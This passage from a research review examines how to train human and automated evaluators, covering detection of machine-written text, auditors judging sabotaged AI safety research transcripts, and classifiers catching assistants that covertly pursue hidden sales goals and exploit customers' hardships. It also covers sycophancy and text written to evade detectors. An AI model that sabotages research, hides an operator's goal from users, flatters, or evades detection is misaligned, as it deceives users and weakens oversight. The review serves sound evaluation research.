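Other experiments suggest that the content of training matters more. Lievens's control group had also rated a practice video, so practice alone cannot explain why his trained assessors did better, although feedback might. In a later experiment, 58 students took the rating test twice before any training, so the researchers could measure the effect of repetition. Training added to their accuracy beyond any gain from repetition. In a laboratory study of rating forms, scales with a built-in frame of reference made raters about as accurate as the full training did. This result suggests that a good definition may help most if raters have it in front of them while they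 judge.

### Recognising machine-written text

Researchers have tried similar training on the output of language models, mostly for the simple property of whether a machine wrote the text. The raters in these studies were briefed on what to look for, so the experiments show what practice adds to briefing.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rater read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Untrained raters were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was its successor, GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

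The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on new groups of raters, using GPT-3:

- **Instructions:** advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- **Examples:** three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation.
- **Comparison:** three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, followed by the same kind of feedback.

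The table averages the results over the three kinds of text. The false-alarm rates and d′ are approximate, calculated from the published figures by assuming that half of the texts were machine-written.

| Training | Correct | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 |

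Only the improvement with examples was statistically significant, and it was not significant for any single kind of text. The comparison group caught as many machine texts as the examples group, but mostly because it had become more likely to call any text machine-written. Training with examples also made people more confident. The share of answers they marked as definite rose from about 50% to 65%, a much larger increase than in accuracy.

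Untrained raters relied on the wrong signs. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 of these raters' comments and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Some raters took good grammar as a sign of a human author, while others took it as a sign of a machine. After training with three practice texts, half of the reasons concerned content, but raters were not much better at judging the texts and their agreement remained close to chance.

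GPT-3 and the 55% figure are both out of date. Later models write differently, and later experiments have given people more practice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. After each pair, a random half of the participants learned whether they had been right, but nobody told them which signs to use.

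The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial, while the other group did not improve. This fits Hauenstein and McCusker's finding that feedback matters, but not their finding that practice helps even without it. Perhaps practice alone helps only people who start with a roughly correct idea of what they are looking for.

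Many of the Czech participants started out wrongly tending to assume that the more readable passage was human, though they found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, they were least accurate when they felt most certain, and scored below chance at the top of the confidence scale. With feedback, people who were very confident were usually right. This closer link between confidence and accuracy may be as valuable to an evaluation as the gain in accuracy, because a client has to decide how seriously to take a confident report.

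### Experts nobody had trained

A small group of people who had never had feedback on the task did much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 English articles, half of them machine-written. On the first 60, four people with little or no experience of using language models for writing identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1. Five experienced users identified 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%, a d′ of about 3.3. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of those five misclassified one.

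But Russell and colleagues had selected these experts for their accuracy. One came from a pilot group of five. The other four were the only ones to qualify out of ten recruits, all of whom edited machine-written text and used language models often. To qualify, candidates had to classify four of five difficult articles correctly, and then at least 90% of the full set of 60. The experts' results on those 60 articles therefore partly reflect how they were selected. The other 240 articles were a fair test, because the researchers did not use them to choose anyone.

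The selection may also explain why Milička's team found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did. The team asked about use in general, and many people who use a chatbot every day never edit its prose. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also reports that seeing more mixed human and AI content online does not improve detection. Most people seem to learn little from exposure without correction, and Russell's experts may be the minority who learn from it anyway.

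In the later batches, the researchers tested whether the experts could also recognise articles that were written by other models or disguised to avoid detection. For the last batch, they compiled the experts' lists of giveaways into a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to write articles that would evade a reader who followed it. The table shows how many of each batch's 30 machine-written articles each expert caught.

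| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| 2 | 29 | 24 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| 3 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Expert 3 had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which worked until a model began to use them. The other four experts coped with the change, partly because they relied on different signs, such as how natural the quotations sounded. Expert 2 depended heavily on a list of typical AI words and did worse on Claude, which overuses different words. In that batch, Expert 2 wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written.

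The guidebook, a written description of what the experts look for, was a poor substitute for their experience, at least for a model of GPT-4o's generation. When Russell and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o as instructions for judging the articles, the model's overall hit rate rose from 71% to 76% and its false-alarm rate from 7% to 9%. Of the 30 disguised articles, it caught one with the guidebook and two without it.

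Newer work gives little reason to think that ordinary readers have become good at recognising machine-written text. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish machine-written news from human news. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements but declined after about 30, as they increasingly answered "fake", probably from fatigue. A long training session could therefore undo some of its own benefit. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that an Amazon review calling a book machine-written does not by itself show whether the reviewer recognised the signs or was mistaken about them.

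Expert 3's failure may also be hard to prevent by teaching people a better list of signs. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to separate human from AI text. The probes did well on short chats, newspaper passages and textbook summaries, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70, but a property that marked AI text in one collection could mark human text in another. When the models were asked directly who had written a text, their answers did not reflect the information the probes had found, so a judge model's internal activity can apparently contain the evidence it needs without the model using it in its verdict.

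### New cases and new properties

Nearly all of these experiments test people on the property they practised recognising. Lievens's trainees learned three dimensions and then rated new candidates on those three. Milička's participants saw new passages each time but always answered the same question. Such results show that people can apply a construct to new cases. They give little evidence about whether someone who has learned to recognise poor planning would also notice that a candidate was lying if nobody had mentioned honesty.

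Wirz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Macan and others in which the benefits of assessor training carried over to other performance appraisals. This is evidence of wider transfer, but only to a new setting, which does not require assessors to recognise a construct that the training left out. In Russell's experiment, the signs changed while the property stayed the same, yet one expert in five went from catching nearly every machine-written article to catching none.

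The two kinds of assessor training might also differ in how well they help people notice properties the training didn't cover, which the existing comparisons would not show. Frame-of-reference training teaches people to apply particular definitions, so they may ignore whatever falls outside them. Observation training is less effective on the dimensions it covers, but the habit of writing down what happened before judging it could help with any property. Researchers could check this with little extra work by having one of the videotaped candidates contradict himself about his qualifications, then asking every group at the end whether they had noticed anything else.

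## What training AI evaluators to identify a property would require

No published controlled trial seems to have tested whether training helps AI auditors or red-teamers recognise a named property in behaviour they have not seen before. Such training is called "construct-identification training" here, though that doesn't seem to be an established term. Without such a trial, anyone designing a course has to infer what would work from research on assessors, readers and automated classifiers, and some of those inferences may be wrong.

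The closest evidence comes from auditors who learned the right answer after every audit. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to judge whether records of AI safety experiments showed sabotage. A human researcher had produced 10 of the records honestly and deliberately reached a wrong conclusion in the other 12. The auditors had a definition of sabotage, with examples of what did and did not count. They worked on each record for 90 minutes with help from AI tools, then learned whether it was sabotaged and how.

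The evaluators did little better than chance over 104 audits. At one cut-off they flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.52. Their estimates of the probability of sabotage were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time. They showed no improvement with practice.

Shenoy and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this, because many auditors completed only a few audits and the later ones involved different projects. There was also no comparison group without feedback. The corrections may also have come too slowly for auditors to learn much from them. An auditor who completed four audits received four corrections in six hours, while the Czech readers who learned to recognise machine-written text received 17 on short passages. The sabotaged projects also contained 33 different faults between them, so learning about one may not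 have helped much with the next.

### A definition and its near neighbours

Suppose the course is about sycophancy. It could define a model as sycophantic when the substance of its answers shifts, without good reason, towards what the user seems to want. This is more usable than "telling users what they want to hear", which is a reasonable description but one that trainees could apply to any pleasant reply. The definition needs cases on both sides of the boundary, such as these invented ones.

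| Situation | Reply | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| The user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason | Apologises for the confusion and repeats the answer | No, this is politeness |
| Same | Apologises and adopts the user's wrong answer | Yes |
| The user points out a real mistake | Thanks the user and corrects it | No, the user supplied a good reason |
| The user shares a weak essay | Praises the effort, then explains the main fault | No |
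| Same | Offers no praise, but leaves out a fault it mentions when the essay is by a stranger | Yes, without a flattering word |
| The user offers a plausible but wrong argument | Accepts it | Unclear, because the model may have been genuinely persuaded |

Researchers must also distinguish politeness from sycophancy. Slater and colleagues took their example transcripts of sycophancy from a test that asks a model "Are you sure?" after it answers. The test's original scoring detected apologies but not whether the model had changed its answer, so the researchers added a judge model to check. An evaluator trained on the original scores would have learned to recognise apologies rather than sycophancy.

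Similar properties also cause errors in a study of sales assistants. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise replies that use a customer's difficulties to push one option. In one example, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The airline had secretly instructed the assistant to promote the voucher, so it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now". Without that instruction, the same model recommended the refund every time.

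The classifiers missed more of these replies when the customer had disclosed a difficulty than when she had said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. On replies from openly available models, one of the best classifiers missed 15% to 29% in the first case and 8% to 16% in the second. Jiang and colleagues suggest that replies to people in difficulty often mention the difficulty to express sympathy, so comforting and exploitative sentences share many words. A course on sycophancy would face the same problem with courtesy, so it should spend much of its time on courteous replies that are not sycophantic.

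Trainees also need to see the whole exchange. A further test used pairs of exchanges that differed only in how the customer described her situation, so that the same reply was exploitative in one and not in the other. A classifier that read only the reply did no better than chance on these pairs, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96% of the time. Likewise, nobody can tell from "You're right, I apologise" alone whether the model has corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer.

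### Practice models that separate tone from substance

The trainer needs models with a known property and clean models for comparison. A simple pair would be a warm model that gives way to mistaken users and a blunt one that does not. But a trainee could classify both correctly by listening to the tone, and would then have learned the wrong lesson. Four models avoid this:

| | Gives way to mistaken users | Keeps its correct answer |
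|---|---|---|
| **Warm tone** | Sycophantic | Clean |
| **Blunt tone** | Sycophantic | Clean |

An evaluator who relies on warmth will flag both warm models and neither of the blunt ones. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate will both be 50%, giving a d′ of zero, and the feedback will show her that warmth is the wrong cue.

"Clean" has to be a matter of degree, because ordinary models sometimes give way too. In the sales study, the openly available models pushed the option the operator would later ask for in 13.9% of replies, even without being instructed to. The trainer should measure how often each practice model gives way and make sure the rates for clean models and models with the planted behaviour are far apart, say 5% and 40%. It would also be sensible to plant the behaviour in more than one way, since the AuditBench results depended heavily on how the researchers planted it.

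### Practice in provoking the behaviour

An auditor has to get a model to show sycophancy as well as recognise it in a transcript. Jiang and colleagues used a procedure that a trainer could adapt. Before giving a model any hidden goal, they asked it each two-option question 20 times. They kept a question only if the model gave at least 12 clear answers and at least 80% of those agreed. They then made the option the model chose less often the hidden goal, so a shift towards it was unlikely to be random.

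To test for sycophancy, a trainee could ask a model the same factual question 20 times without expressing a view. Suppose it is right 19 times. She then starts 20 new conversations and objects to the correct answer, and the model ends up right in 11. Some of that drop may come from the model reconsidering whenever a user questions its answer, so she runs another 20 in which she only says "please check that", and it ends up right in 17. The more relevant comparison is between 17 and 11, because the user prompts a second look in both cases but disagrees in only one.

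After each exercise, the trainer would tell trainees how often the model really gives way and which of their prompts were good tests. Early practice should probably use short transcripts, each followed by the right answer and the reason for it, so that trainees receive dozens of corrections in a day. Longer investigations of live models could come later. Feedback has to cover false alarms as well as misses, or trainees may learn to flag everything. Trainees should also state how confident they are, since feedback made the Czech readers' confidence more informative.

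### When training on one form does not help with another

There is direct evidence that training automated evaluators can achieve more than briefing them. Jiang and colleagues gave judge models a question that described the exploitative replies, but no labelled examples, and the best judge averaged 62% accuracy. Much smaller classifiers, trained on about 5,000 labelled replies, reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also read the customer's message. The judge models were among the smaller and cheaper ones available, so a stronger one might narrow the gap. The classifiers did far worse when trained on only about 800 examples.

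The same study shows how narrow such training can be. In a second task, the classifiers had to decide whether a reply that pushed an option came from an assistant with a hidden goal or from one that favoured the option without being told to. The researchers gave some assistants an overt instruction, which only stated the goal, and others a covert instruction, which also told them to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser.

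The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one reply from an assistant with a goal and one from an assistant without. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives the first a higher score. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on where anyone sets the threshold for raising a flag. If both sets of scores form equally wide bell curves, AUROC converts into d′:

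d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Classifiers trained on overt replies had an AUROC of 94.9% on new overt replies but only 61.2% on covert ones (equivalent to a d′ of about 0.4). On covert replies from models they had never seen, they scored 53.3%, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on covert replies reached 95.5% on covert replies (equivalent to a d′ of about 2.4). The covert replies therefore contained enough information to reveal the goal, but the classifiers trained on overt replies had not learned which signs to use.

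The researchers then added two more ways of hiding the goal: writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts. The table shows AUROC for each combination, with training sets of equal size. Its figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate experiment.

| Trained on | Tested on overt | Neutral adviser | Caring friend | Plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 93.8% | 59.2% | 88.3% | 48.0% |
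| Neutral adviser | 57.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| Caring friend | 72.9% | 80.5% | 99.5% | 59.3% |
| Plain facts | 45.9% | 79.8% | 53.2% | 99.6% |
| The three styles not being tested | 63.9% | 81.7% | 94.7% | 79.8% |

Learning to recognise the subtle cases did not make the obvious ones easy, as classifiers trained on the neutral adviser scored only 57.9% on overt replies. Training on a mixture of styles did not always beat training on the best single style. On plain facts, the mixture scored 79.8%, while the neutral adviser alone scored 92.8%. But the mixture avoided the worst results, which matters because a trainer does not know in advance which style will best prepare people for a form nobody has seen yet.

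The drop also depended on the task. Classifiers trained on overt replies still recognised exploitation of the customer's difficulty when the goal was covert (89.4%, compared with 88.6% on overt replies). They failed only at judging where the push came from, because they had to infer an instruction that, unlike exploitation, isn't visible in the conversation. Exploitation was harder to recognise when the customer's kind of difficulty was missing from the training examples, with an AUROC of 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for classifiers trained on the same number of examples covering every kind.

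All these figures concern classifiers, which can rely on word patterns that a person would ignore. Someone who had learned to spot a disguised sales pitch would probably still notice an open one. The study's only human comparison is two annotators who judged 50 overt and 50 covert pushes. They were right on 64% and 80% of the overt ones and 56% and 66% of the covert ones. The samples are too small to conclude much from, and the annotators had not taken a course in the task.

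Even so, the results are a reason to vary the examples in a course on sycophancy and to keep some kinds for the test. Trainees could practise on factual disputes, feedback on essays and political opinions, with both effusive and restrained replies. The test could use medical advice, written in a style that none of the practice models used. If trainees did well on new factual disputes but badly on medical advice, they would have learned to recognise one form of sycophancy rather than sycophancy in general.

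### The test that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether such a course works by varying both training and briefing. They would randomly assign evaluators either to the course or to the same number of hours examining models with an open-ended instruction and no feedback. A few weeks later, all the evaluators would examine a new set of models. Half of each group would be told to "check for sycophancy", and the other half would be told only to "write down anything that worries you".

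The test set would include sycophantic models, clean models (some warm, some blunt), and models with a property the course never mentioned, such as claiming to have run code when they had not. Models with the unmentioned property would show whether the course makes people miss other things. The planted-fault studies in other professions never measured this possible drawback of a narrow briefing. Another group of evaluators, trained on a different property, would show whether any benefit was specific to sycophancy or came from practice with feedback in general.

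The people who score the reports should not know which group each evaluator was in. They also need a rule, set beforehand, for scoring remarks such as "the tone is off". If an evaluator reports a fault that nobody planted, the researchers should test the model for that fault before counting the report as a false alarm.

The table shows one possible outcome for the sycophantic and clean models, with invented figures.

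| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, open instruction | 15% | 5% | 0.61 |
| Untrained, told to check | 55% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Trained, open instruction | 35% | 5% | 1.26 |
| Trained, told to check | 85% | 15% | 2.07 |

In this example, the briefing makes untrained people much more likely to report sycophancy but hardly any better at telling which models have it. The course improves discrimination under both instructions. Trained people do better still with the briefing, perhaps because they know how to provoke the behaviour but don't think to try until asked. Trained evaluators given the open instruction would still miss 65% of the sycophantic models, so training does not replace the briefing here.

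Such a trial would need about 93 independent judgements of sycophantic models in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%. Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the trial would need more if each person made several.

### How many cases it takes to certify an evaluator

A trial shows whether a course works on average, but an organisation that hires auditors may want to know whether a particular person can detect sycophancy. A short test can only estimate this roughly. If an auditor finds 16 of 20 sycophantic models, her observed hit rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

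Suppose that the organisation wants to be 95% confident that her hit rate is above 80%. The shortest test that can support this is 14 models, and she has to find all of them. Someone whose true hit rate was exactly 80% would manage that with a probability of 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 models the probability would be 5.5%, just over the limit. But the 14-model test would also reject most good evaluators. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer:

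| Sycophantic models in the test | Must find at least | Chance that someone with a 90% hit rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 34% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |

The test also has to measure false alarms. To show with the same confidence that her false-alarm rate is below 10%, she must examine 29 clean models without flagging any. To show that it is below 5%, she must examine 59. Even the shortest combined test, with 14 sycophantic models and 29 clean ones, would take about 65 hours if she spent 90 minutes on each model. An organisation could find the time to test how well she recognises sycophancy in saved transcripts, but probably not how well she investigates live models. It could more easily certify a course or a procedure by pooling the results of many evaluators, although pooled results would be weak evidence of any one evaluator's skill.

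These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Using 14 transcripts from one sycophantic model would be closer to testing the evaluator on the same case 14 times. A pass also applies only to the property and the kinds of model in the test. For a classifier, at least, a test result can be badly misleading once the disguise changes, as the drop in AUROC from 94.9% to 61.2% shows.

### Alternatives to training

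If a definition is clear enough to train evaluators, it is often clear enough to write a test. For example, a developer that defines sycophancy as changing an answer without a good reason can automate the repeated-question exercise and test how a model responds to thousands of disagreements before each release. For known properties, such a test is probably cheaper than a trained auditor and easier to repeat. A trained auditor would be more useful for forms of the property that the test's designers did not think of, if the training transfers to them. Disclosure could sometimes replace detection. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants, which evaluators could then look up.

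Another option is to spend the money on more evaluators working separately. Shenoy and colleagues compared one auditor's report after 90 minutes with the combined reports of three auditors after 30 minutes each. The single report scored 25.2% for identifying the major faults, and the three shorter ones together scored 39.0%. This comparison was calculated afterwards from audits that were all planned to last 90 minutes, and it assumes that somebody can pick out the correct diagnoses from up to 15 guesses. Even with several auditors, 16 of the 33 faults were not identified, even partially, by any human auditor. The auditors also all had the same briefing, so the results are weak evidence of what separate unbriefed teams would add.

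Better automated auditors may also be an alternative to training people. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1% for identifying the faults, compared with 21.9% for the human auditors, although it could not run experiments and received no feedback. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The human auditors also found one fault that all nine AI models missed, so the models could not have fully replaced them.

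Tools can also guide people while they work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, to find faults in a shopping assistant. The students first saw definitions of eight kinds of fault and a demonstration. Each then worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested messages to send, pointed out possible faults and drafted reports.

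With the agents, the average share of messages that provoked a fault rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of kinds of attack students tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. But 35 of the 71 students provoked no faults in either session. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9%) than in the unassisted one (4.4%), so they may have learned from the suggestions. This is uncertain, because the students who chose to keep writing their own messages may have differed from the rest. Some students also said that the suggestions limited them, and that after using a few they began to write in the same style.

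The agents influenced how students judged replies more than how they searched for faults. The agent that looked for faults flagged 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, although Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful attacks. Some of the other flags may have been correct, since a reply can contain a fault the student was not aiming for, but the large gap suggests many false alarms. When the agent flagged something, the student recorded the same type of fault 96% of the time. Students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. A client who treated those reports as independent findings would largely be counting the agent's opinion repeatedly.

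WeAudit, an earlier tool for ordinary users who audit image generators, leaves the judgement to people. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 users search for harmful images. All struggled to explain which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed a problem. One user noticed that every picture of "poor people" showed the same style of dress but could not say what was wrong with that. OpenAI's testers had a similar difficulty with GPT-4o.

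The finished tool shows the results of two prompts side by side because contrast can help people see which feature matters. In its report form, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like if fixed. Describing the fix is useful even if nobody adopts it, because users have to say what bothered them. With this form, a tester who felt that GPT-4o's tone was off might have written "it would tell the user that the plan is bad", which is close to naming sycophancy.

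In the preliminary sessions, two of the 11 users looked at only the first few examples and based most of their prompts on them, and a practitioner had seen the same thing happen at work. To avoid this, the tool draws three examples at random from a collection of 50. After a user reports one type of problem, it shows examples of other types. A trainer could likewise change the examples between sessions.

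Deng and colleagues report that the tool WeAudit helped 45 users notice and describe problems over three weeks. But Park and colleagues point out that the study evaluated the tool as a whole, so it cannot show which features helped. The users also could not receive the kind of feedback a training course depends on. One practitioner who already used crowdworkers for such audits explained that "we don't have a ground truth either", because everything the workers found was new to the team.
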